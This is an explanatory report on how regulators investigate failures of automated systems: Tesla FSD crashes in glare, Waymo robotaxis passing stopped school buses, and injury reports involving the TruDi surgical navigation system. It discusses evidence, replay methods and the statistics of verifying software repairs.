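NHTSA's inquiry into FSD concerns a more specific fault. FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or airborne dust can blind them. A separate function, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that it fails to detect the problem or warns too late.

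NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it closed that evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles according to Electrek. Electrek says an engineering analysis typically comes before a recall, but neither step is a finding that the cars are defective. The new phase focuses on whether the system can detect reduced visibility and alert drivers early enough for them to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

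NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary phase, counts nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

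That pattern has at least two possible explanations. Glare could have hidden the other vehicle so completely that no software could have found it in the image, in which case the fault lies in the choice of sensors and the missing warning. Or the vehicle may have been visible in the image and the network failed to respond to it. NHTSA's summary does not establish which occurred. To find out, someone has to compare the original images with the network's output frame by frame.

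Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. The one fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the detection system the following day. In April 2025 the company announced that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the glare problem. When NHTSA closed the preliminary phase, it did not know when Tesla had released the detection system update or which cars had it.

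Tesla claimed less in its analysis than in its announcement. It estimated that the updated detection system "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That could mean anything from an earlier alert to no crash at all. Even if the update would have prevented all three, the other six would still have happened.

### Why nine is a minimum

The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

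Analysts can miss relevant crashes if the records are poorly labelled. Suppose a car with FSD engaged hits a stopped van at sunset. To count this among FSD crashes in glare, an analyst must be able to tell that FSD was on in the seconds before the crash, and a person or program must have tagged the video as showing glare. If the only tag is "rear-end collision", a search for glare will miss it. In January 2026, in a separate NHTSA inquiry into traffic violations by FSD, Tesla said that 8,313 records still needed manual review and that it could process about 300 a day, according to Electrek (2026). At that rate, the review would take about four weeks.

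Some crashes may never enter the database. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that Tesla receives no data from a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications equipment. If so, the most serious crashes would be more likely than others to be missing. Electrek reported that in March NHTSA was already examining six further incidents.

Even a complete count of crashes would not establish how dangerous FSD is in glare. People also crash when the sun is in their eyes, and a fair comparison requires knowing how many miles FSD and human drivers each drove in such conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, but not for mileage broken down by visibility. Investigators can use the nine crashes to find a fault in the warning system, but they can't tell from those crashes alone whether FSD does worse than human drivers in the same light.

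### What a regulator has to ask the maker for

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They are a useful list of what an outside investigator lacks, because Tesla holds nearly everything they ask for.

| What NHTSA requested | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version and firmware in each crash | Which policy was driving |
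| Original and annotated video, vehicle logs, and a rendering of the planned path | What the cameras captured and what the software did with it |
| A recreation of the driver's display before the crash | What the driver could have known |
| Number and type of visibility alerts, and the time from the last one to the crash | Whether the driver had time to react |
| Training data and error counts for the visibility detectors | Whether the detectors had seen enough fog, glare and dust |
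| Tests and internal messages behind each design change | What Tesla knew about the limits of its cameras |

Most of the crash requests cover any case in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the system switched itself off during that time.

The request about error counts concerns the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards in any warning system. A visibility detector typically gives each scene a score and raises an alert when the score passes a cutoff. Suppose Tesla tested one on 100 clips with dangerous glare and 10,000 clear ones. With a low cutoff, it might catch 90 of the dangerous clips and raise 500 false alarms. A higher cutoff might cut the false alarms to 50 but catch only 60 of the dangerous clips. The second version would annoy drivers much less but miss four times as many hazards. NHTSA therefore wants the cutoffs,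 the reasons for changing them, and the counts of correct and incorrect alerts. It also wants a record of every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including what Tesla gave up in return.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency has asked why. A log entry showing that the car issued the new version would be weaker evidence that the driver noticed the alert than an entry for the old one.

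Tesla's advertising is part of the inquiry because it may have influenced how closely drivers watched the road. NHTSA infers from the reported circumstances that drivers may not have known that FSD's view had become impaired, or that they had to intervene. The agency lists fifteen public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

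NHTSA also asks for everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document the company had handed over earlier, including the tests and correspondence behind it. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a system that uses only cameras. The title alone is poor evidence that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented such crashes.

In its 24 requests, NHTSA does not ask for the trained network or for a chance to run it. It asks Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved FSD's response in each crash, or to explain why it cannot. The agency can check Tesla's reasoning against the logs and test records, but it has not asked for the means to repeat the experiment. It can fine Tesla for incomplete answers, by up to $27,874 a day for each violation and to a maximum of about $139 million.

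Tesla had until 12 August to respond. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about false braking to 23 September because the company needed more time to find the studies supporting those changes.

### How far FSD is a single network

FSD's design determines what the planned path and the annotated video can explain. Tesla's release notes for version 12, which began to reach customers in early 2024, described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. That fits the company's account of giving up explicit modules. The fatal crash of November 2023 happened before that release, so the nine crashes probably involve more than one design, and an explanation for one crash may not apply to another.

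The information request lists two visibility detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", with separate requests for the training data and cutoffs of each. This suggests that the camera check is at least partly separate from the network that drives. If so, investigators can examine the missing warning much as they would a fault in a modular system, by reading the detector's score at each moment and comparing it with the cutoff.

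The missed vehicles are harder to explain. FSD shows drivers a picture of surrounding traffic, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to recreate it for each crash. In an end-to-end network, unlike a modular system, this picture may be a side product, and the steering and braking may depend on other internal values. The picture may then include cars that had no influence on the planned path, or omit cars that did. It is good evidence of what the driver saw on the display but weaker evidence of why the car didn't brake.

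### Counterfactual replay, step by step

Tesla's estimate of three crashes out of nine is a counterfactual claim, like Volvo's and Uber's claims about the Tempe crash. NHTSA's summary does not describe how Tesla arrived at it. A sound replay of a crash in glare would follow these steps.

1. Collect the original sensor data, the exact software version and the state of the system when the recording begins. A network that remembers earlier frames may act differently if the replay starts too late.
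2. Run the original software on that data and check that it repeats what the log recorded. If it brakes in the replay but did not brake on the road, something is missing and the later steps prove little.
3. Change one thing. This could be the visibility detector, its cutoff, or the glare in the image.
4. Simulate what follows. Once the altered car brakes earlier, it is no longer where the camera was, so the recorded images stop being valid and a simulator has to generate new ones. It also has to assume how other road users would respond.
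5. Add a driver. FSD leaves the driver responsible, so an earlier alert helps only if the driver acts on it.
6. Repeat the run with different assumptions and report how often the crash still happens.

The result can depend on how quickly the driver is assumed to react. In a hypothetical case, a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 65 mph, about 29 metres per second, and the updated detector sounds an alert four seconds before impact, when the car is 116 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 60 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 44 metres before braking and stops with 12 metres to spare. One who takes 2.5 seconds travels 73 metres before braking and hits the vehicle at about 34 mph. The update prevents the crash for the first driver but only makes it less severe for the second, which may be why Tesla chose the vague word "affected".

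Even when every run ends without a crash, the replay does not show why the original network failed. Suppose the old software missed a stopped van in low sun and the new software brakes for it. The new version might handle brightness better, so that the van stands out from the background. It might have been trained on more stopped vans. Or it might brake more readily whenever the picture is unclear, without detecting the van at all. Any of these would produce the same successful replay. A regulator assessing the repair needs to know whether the new version avoids this crash, and the replay would show that it does, but only in the recorded situation. Judging whether the repair works across a whole fleet requires data from the road.

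To find out what went wrong in the old network, an investigator has to keep it unchanged and vary the scene. If the old network brakes when the glare is removed, glare contributed to the failure. If it still doesn't brake, the investigator can replace the van with an ordinary car or move the van to another position in the lane. Such tests identify the conditions under which the network fails, but not, by themselves, where inside the network information about the van was lost.

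The six crashes that the update would not have affected should be examined in the same way. If the cameras could still see well enough in some of them, a better visibility detector would not have helped, and the fault lies in the driving network. If the cameras could not see well enough and the updated detector would still have missed this, the update is inadequate. These faults call for different recalls, and knowing only that the update would have affected three of the nine crashes is not enough to establish either one.

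### What cars must record

Replay is possible only if the car has kept the data. American rules require much less data than investigators needed in the Tesla cases. An event data recorder stores basic readings such as speed, braking and accelerator position when a car crashes. The federal standard specifies what a recorder must capture if a carmaker fits one, and for years it required only the last five seconds before the crash. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends this period to twenty seconds.

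UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that drive in a motorway lane without constant supervision, requires another kind of recorder. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrides it. The United States does not apply this regulation, which would not cover supervised systems such as FSD anyway.

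| Question after a crash | Event data recorder | UN automated-driving recorder | Sensor video and internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and did anyone brake? | Yes | Not in detail | Usually |
| Was the system on, and did it ask the driver to take over? | Not required | Yes | Usually |
| Was the camera blinded? | No | No | Yes |
| Had the software detected the vehicle ahead? | No | No | Yes, if the software computes and stores this |

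Pedal position and speed, the readings that matter most in Katy, are in the table's first row, which is why investigators had an answer within a month. Answering the questions about glare requires data from the last two rows, which no American rule requires a company to keep.

Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, led the NTSB to call for stronger rules. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a motorway and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another hit two stationary cars and killed two people. In both cases, the recorded data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact.

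The NTSB (2026) concluded in March that the drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. It also found that Ford's driver monitoring could miss glances away from the road, and could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

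The NTSB pointed out that manufacturers often lack the information they need to report crashes involving driver assistance. A standing NHTSA order requires them to report these crashes, but no federal rule requires the systems to record data in a crash. In recommendations to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, the NTSB called for requirements for crash recording and automatic crash notification, along with performance standards and better driver monitoring.

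### Who gets to read the records

A recording requirement would not by itself give outsiders access to the data. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer with no direct knowledge of the Key Largo case, explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a crashed Tesla sends some of its data to the company and keeps a fuller set on a memory card behind the dashboard. The card's proprietary format is very laborious to decode. Koopman advised owners to make sure that nobody touches the computer after a serious crash. An insurer that writes off the car may sell it for parts, along with the card.

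Recovering data without Tesla's help is also becoming harder. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could no longer extract the same file from a newly crashed car.

The public sees less than NHTSA does. Under the standing order, companies have been able to ask the agency to withhold the software version and the written description of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla has often done so. A reader can then learn that a Tesla crashed on a certain date with driver assistance engaged, but not whether the sun was in its cameras. In the glare inquiry, Tesla may similarly submit a full version of its answers to NHTSA and a redacted one for publication, if it justifies each claim of confidentiality. If it claims the crash videos or the detectors' error counts as trade secrets and the agency agrees, independent engineers won't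 be able to test the conclusions NHTSA publishes.

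## Waymo and stopped school buses: testing whether a software repair worked

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed its software and issued a recall, but the violations continued. This tested the repair across a whole fleet, which a crash replay does not do.

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

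### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along its left side, passing students getting off and then the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October, based on a media report about this one incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

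Austin's school district soon found violations by Waymo cars. It had cameras on all its buses, but it reviewed the footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta case, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. No bus driver had reported a problem. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers said they knew of 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school travel hours, and Waymo declined.

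Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. They are weaker evidence of a failed repair than the letter suggests. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), states that the update reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have been running the old software. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the update by the time Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

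Violations after 17 November are better evidence of whether the repair worked. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of tests with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the district's count had reached 24. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. On 23 January the NTSB opened its own investigation.

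In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall corrected the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's completion date (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", which does not contradict NHTSA's statement.

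### What the recall repaired

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include buses. The recall filing describes how this courtesy turned into a violation.

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, had changed how the car predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new method, the software sometimes concluded that the car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
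3. The software gave clearing the way priority over staying still, and the car drove on.

The November update reversed that priority. Waymo says the courtesy feature existed before August without causing this behaviour, so the fault arose when a change to prediction interacted with an older planning rule.

This explanation fits cars that stop and then restart too early, but it does not obviously fit the other violations. Austin's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said some cars had not stopped at all. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the August release, although the district did not publish a date for each violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, fewer than the violations Austin alone had recorded by 20 November. The difference could mean that some violations had other causes, or only that some never led to a citation.

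Waymo explained the Atlanta video separately, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The recall filing dates the first known event to the same day, but it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and states that Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. The filing does not identify this event as the one in the video.

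### The remote worker who answered "No"

The recall filing does not mention the cause of a violation on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 that morning, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what happened next.

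1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
4. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and people were driving five of them.

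Waymo says its remote workers advise the cars "but do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). That description fits this case, but the car drove on after receiving wrong advice. The wrong answer was probably part of the cause, since the question would have served little purpose if "Yes" had led to the same action. It cannot be the whole cause, because the software had not determined for itself whether the signals were active, even in good light with the car stationary. It also accepted the answer without any check strong enough to keep the car still. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim.

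The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its account leaves out what the worker could see, how long the worker took to answer and whether a passing car blocked the view. Those details would help show whether workers need different training, more time or better images.

Outsiders also lack the figures to judge how often this happens. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its workers intervene, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. If, hypothetically, the cars sent 500 questions about school buses a week and workers wrongly answered "No" to one in 500, remote assistance alone would produce about one violation a week.

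### One behaviour, several causes

A bus camera records a Waymo car going past an extended stop arm. At least four different faults could produce that same video.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | A repair that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| The software concludes that the car is blocking the bus | Waymo's recall filing | Give staying still priority over clearing the way |
| A remote worker gives a wrong answer | NTSB's account of 12 January | Better images, a second opinion, or a rule that keeps the car still |
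| Something hides the lights and stop arm from the car | Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta case | Assume that children may be boarding until the car has a clear view |
| The software recognises the bus or its signals too late | Hafezizadeh's statement that some cars never stopped | More training and testing on approaches to school buses |

The evidence for the last two is thin, and some violations may have involved more than one fault. Still, the table shows how violations can continue even when a repair works as intended. Suppose a fleet commits 20 violations in a month, 12 because of the courtesy rule and eight for other reasons. An update that eliminates the courtesy-rule violations would leave eight. If the fleet then doubled, the monthly count would rise to 16, and the update would appear to have achieved little.

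To separate the causes, an investigator has to sort the incidents by whether the car stopped first, whether it registered the stop arm, and whether it sent a question to a remote worker. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this information, including the time of each call for remote assistance, the car's planned path, and its predictions for other road users. NHTSA also told Waymo to explain each decision and, where video alone did not fully explain the car's behaviour, to add views of whatever else had influenced it. NHTSA sent the request on 3 December 2025, nearly six weeks before the remote worker's wrong answer.

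### How many clean encounters it takes

Suppose a fault causes a violation in a share $p$ of encounters with stopped school buses. If encounters are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

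After 100 encounters with stopped school buses without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 3%. If the rate were higher, 100 encounters in a row without a violation would occur less than 5% of the time.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If, for example, there were 3,000 encounters in a week before the repair and two ended in a violation, the violation rate would be one in 1,500.

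| Claim to establish | Clean encounters needed | Time at 3,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is below the old one in 1,500 | 4,500 | 1.5 weeks |
| The rate is at least ten times lower | 45,000 | 15 weeks |
| The rate is at least a hundred times lower | 450,000 | 150 weeks, or about four school years |

Data from a large fleet can therefore show a modest improvement quickly, but a staged test reveals very little about a rare fault. If the December session with seven buses had produced 60 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 5%. A fault that appears once in 1,500 encounters would have been missed in 96% of such sessions, so the violations that followed are not surprising.

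The calculation depends on several conditions that are easy to break:

- Somebody has to check every encounter that counts towards $n$. An encounter that nobody reviewed is not a clean one.
- The encounters have to resemble those in which the fault appears. Ten thousand buses on wide, open streets do not test a car leaving a driveway that a bus is blocking.
- The software has to stay the same in every respect that matters. Waymo traces the original fault to a routine release, so a later release could bring it back, and the count should then restart.
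- The count has to start on a date chosen in advance. One that starts just after the last violation is bound to begin with a clean run.

A single violation does not ruin the test, but it raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

Waymo's statement about citations does not meet these conditions, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it and the police act. The statement is still meaningful evidence. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, which would have brought about 30 violations in Austin alone at the rate the city recorded in autumn 2025. If Austin's cameras kept running and the police kept issuing citations as before, luck cannot plausibly explain a drop to zero. Later software, different instructions to remote workers or routes that avoid school buses could each have produced the drop, so it would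 not show which change was responsible.

### Why counts before and after an update mislead

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the repair is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine school weeks before 17 November 2025, and about 35 school weeks passed between that date and the recall query. If NHTSA's count covers both periods and the repair had no effect, about 80% of the incidents would come after the repair simply because the second period was longer.

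The fleet also grew, and Waymo's weekly mileage rose from about two million in October 2025 to more than four million in February 2026. With twice the driving after the update, an unchanged rate would put nearly 90% of incidents in the later period. "Most" could mean 55%, which would suggest a large improvement, or 95%, which would suggest none. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes from the agency's filing that the totals are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the share. The agency's statement does establish that violations continued after every car had the update.

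Reporting changed at the same time. Austin's count rose from zero to 19 partly because officials began to look for violations. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Atlanta depends on people who happen to see a violation. Its lower count may therefore reflect fewer observers. Some published totals are also out of date. Press reports on the November 2026 query repeated Austin's 19 and gave six for Atlanta, although Austin had counted 24 and Atlanta nine by January.

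A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped school buses, separately for each software version and city, and count only buses with cameras. NHTSA asked Waymo for each car's number of encounters, but neither the agency nor Waymo has published the answer.

### Fewer injuries overall

Waymo's crash record looks very different from its school-bus record. The company had already reported a roughly tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Peña (2026) also said its cars had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers would have over the same distance. In a later comparison covering 170 million miles, Waymo reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with any injury, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026).

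Analysts divide Waymo's crashes by its miles and compare the result with a human crash rate for the same cities, types of road and conditions. Waymo knows its own mileage exactly, but the human rate is an estimate from crash records and traffic data. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so analysts correct for the missing ones. That uncertainty matters less for serious injuries, which are usually recorded.

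Serious crashes are rare, so Waymo's low count could partly reflect luck. Waymo estimates that its fleet, which drives just over four million miles a week, prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days. Together with the 92% figure, this implies that over 170 million miles human drivers would have about 40 such crashes and Waymo about three. Even if Waymo had been lucky and its true average over that distance were nine, its rate would be less than a quarter of the human one. The mileage is too small for a firm comparison of deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

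Insurance claims offer a partial check from a different kind of record, although Waymo also took part in this research. Its study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and estimated that bodily injury claims fell by 92%.

Koopman's more basic objection is that Waymo accumulated its miles with many versions of the software, and a good record under earlier versions did not predict how the August release would behave around school buses. Average performance across past versions is reasonable evidence about the next one only if testing reliably catches new faults, and testing did not catch the fault in the August release.

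On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and, based on a model of a human driver, that an attentive person in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is a fair comparison of reaction and braking, but it assumes the same starting situation, so it does not address whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

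### How a safer fleet can have a dangerous fault

Peña has also said that Waymo performs more safely around school buses than human drivers do. Koopman roughly estimates that its violation rate was perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Austin school district records allow a crude check. They show a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 190 per school week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week made up about 0.8%. Americans drive roughly 190 miles a week per person, or about 190 million miles a week for a city of nearly a million people. Waymo would have had to drive about 1.5 million miles a week in Austin for 0.8% to be a proportionate share. That is three quarters of its national total at the time, and it also served four other metropolitan areas. Its cars may have met more buses per mile than the average driver does, but the gap is wide enough to make Koopman's view more credible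 than Peña's for that autumn.

Both records can be accurate because encounters with school buses make up a tiny part of all driving. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a school bus, and a robotaxi fleet causes 18 over the same distance, ten of them at school buses. The fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes overall but ten times as many at school buses. Waymo reported no collisions in its actual violations, so they added nothing to its injury figures.

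The lack of collisions is weak evidence that passing the buses was safe. Austin and Atlanta had together counted 33 violations by January. With no collision in 33 cases, the 95% upper bound on the collision risk is 3/33, or about 9% per violation. The real risk is probably far lower, since the cars were still using their sensors to avoid pedestrians, but the count alone is not enough to establish that.

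Defenders of driverless cars can reasonably argue that a large reduction in injuries outweighs a rare fault. This is a strong argument against withdrawing the whole fleet, but a weaker one against the district's request, which concerned certain hours on school days. Koopman lists other limited measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Any of these would have kept most of the benefit while Waymo looked for the remaining causes of the fault.

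### Who can find the cause, and who can order a repair

No single authority is clearly responsible for a school-bus violation that doesn't involve a crash. US federal law sets standards for vehicles, while states regulate drivers. Austin police could issue citations to Waymo, but Koopman points out that a human driver would probably have lost their licence after dozens of such violations, and Texas imposed no comparable penalty on Waymo.

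Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for another kind of investigator, a statutory inspector of incidents involving self-driving vehicles. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

| | NHTSA | NTSB | British inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find safety defects and see that makers correct them | Determine probable cause and recommend changes | Identify and reduce risks from self-driving vehicles, without assigning blame |
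| Access to evidence | Can demand records and data, and fine a company that withholds them | Can subpoena evidence | Can enter premises and require people to provide information |
| Power to force a repair | Can order a recall | None | None, but the authority that approves vehicles can suspend or withdraw approval |

NHTSA can also prompt a recall without ordering one. On 24 November 2025, Topka emailed Waymo on the agency's behalf to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later. In its filing, Waymo attributed the decision to a review that included how often human drivers pass school buses, so the email's influence is plausible but unproven.

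The NTSB works more slowly, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. But the agency can address recommendations to Waymo, regulators and school districts about the same incident, and other companies can learn from findings that Waymo might otherwise keep to itself. However, the NTSB rated several of NHTSA's and the Department of Transportation's responses to its earlier recommendations as unacceptable. Waymo and the Austin school district are both parties to the investigation.

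The British Act also requires a vehicle to be able to travel "legally" before it can be approved as self-driving. The Act defines this as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Officials will have to decide what rate is acceptable for each kind of infraction, and how many recorded encounters a company must supply to show that its vehicle meets that rate.

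## AI in the operating theatre and on the ward: what injury reports can show

Outsiders could compare Waymo's violations with a rough number of encounters with school buses, but nobody routinely publishes how often a medical device is used without harm. When a patient is harmed in an operation that involved AI, the public record is often a short report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Most of these AI devices advise a clinician rather than act by themselves, so an investigator has to explain the clinician's decision as well as the software's output.

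### What the TruDi system does

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System inside the sinuses, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. The FDA's 2023 clearance summary for version 3, reproduced by Innolitics, describes how the system works.

1. The surgical team loads a CT scan of the patient's head and uses a probe to line it up with the patient's face.
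2. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument.
3. The computer calculates the tip's position from that current ten times a second. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement.
4. The screen shows the tip as an icon on top of the scan.

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two features that used machine learning. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument comes near them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

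According to these descriptions, machine learning labels the map and suggests a route, while magnetic tracking locates the instrument. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about the instrument's location, so the first causes to suspect are the sensor, the alignment of the scan and the conventional software. The AI could still have contributed. A surgeon misled by a label a few millimetres out of place might describe the problem as a wrong location, and the update that added the new features could have disrupted older code.

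A system that meets its specification can also mislead surgeons. TruDi's specified accuracy is a root-mean-square error of 2 millimetres, so some errors will be larger. The bone between the deepest sinus and the carotid artery can be less than a millimetre thick.

### Eight reports before the AI, at least 100 after

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Reuters, February 2026) compared FDA records from before and after the change. Before it, the agency had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between late 2021 and November 2025, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. Reportedly, one patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two others had strokes after damage to a major artery.

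Reports rose from roughly three a year to 24. As with Waymo's school-bus violations, heavier use and closer reporting can raise such a count by themselves. If surgeons used TruDi four times as often after 2021 and staff became twice as likely to report a problem, reports would rise eightfold with no change in risk. If use and reporting stayed the same, problems with the device became about nine times as common. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure the risk, because the published reports do not include the number of operations and the FDA warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

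Two recalls show that TruDi could display an instrument wrongly for reasons unrelated to its AI. In March 2019, well before the AI features were added, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because calibration faults made the system show the tip at the wrong angle, according to an FDA notice (2020). The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers 141 systems running software version 2.3.1, which showed the tip of one type of curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. A design change could in principle involve a learned component, but the fault affected particular curettes, which suggests the problem was in how the software handled those instruments.

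### Two strokes and one surgeon

Both patients who had strokes have sued. Erin Ralph had her operation in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had hers in May 2023. Each alleges that TruDi's AI contributed to a carotid artery injury during a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. The 2023 recall is unlikely to explain either case, since it concerned curettes.

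Fernihough alleges in the suit that Acclarent wanted AI partly as a marketing tool and set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the technology. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measured. Mislabelling one structure in five would be alarming, but an 80% overlap between the software's outline of a small artery and an expert's might be respectable. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps the supporting documents confidential.

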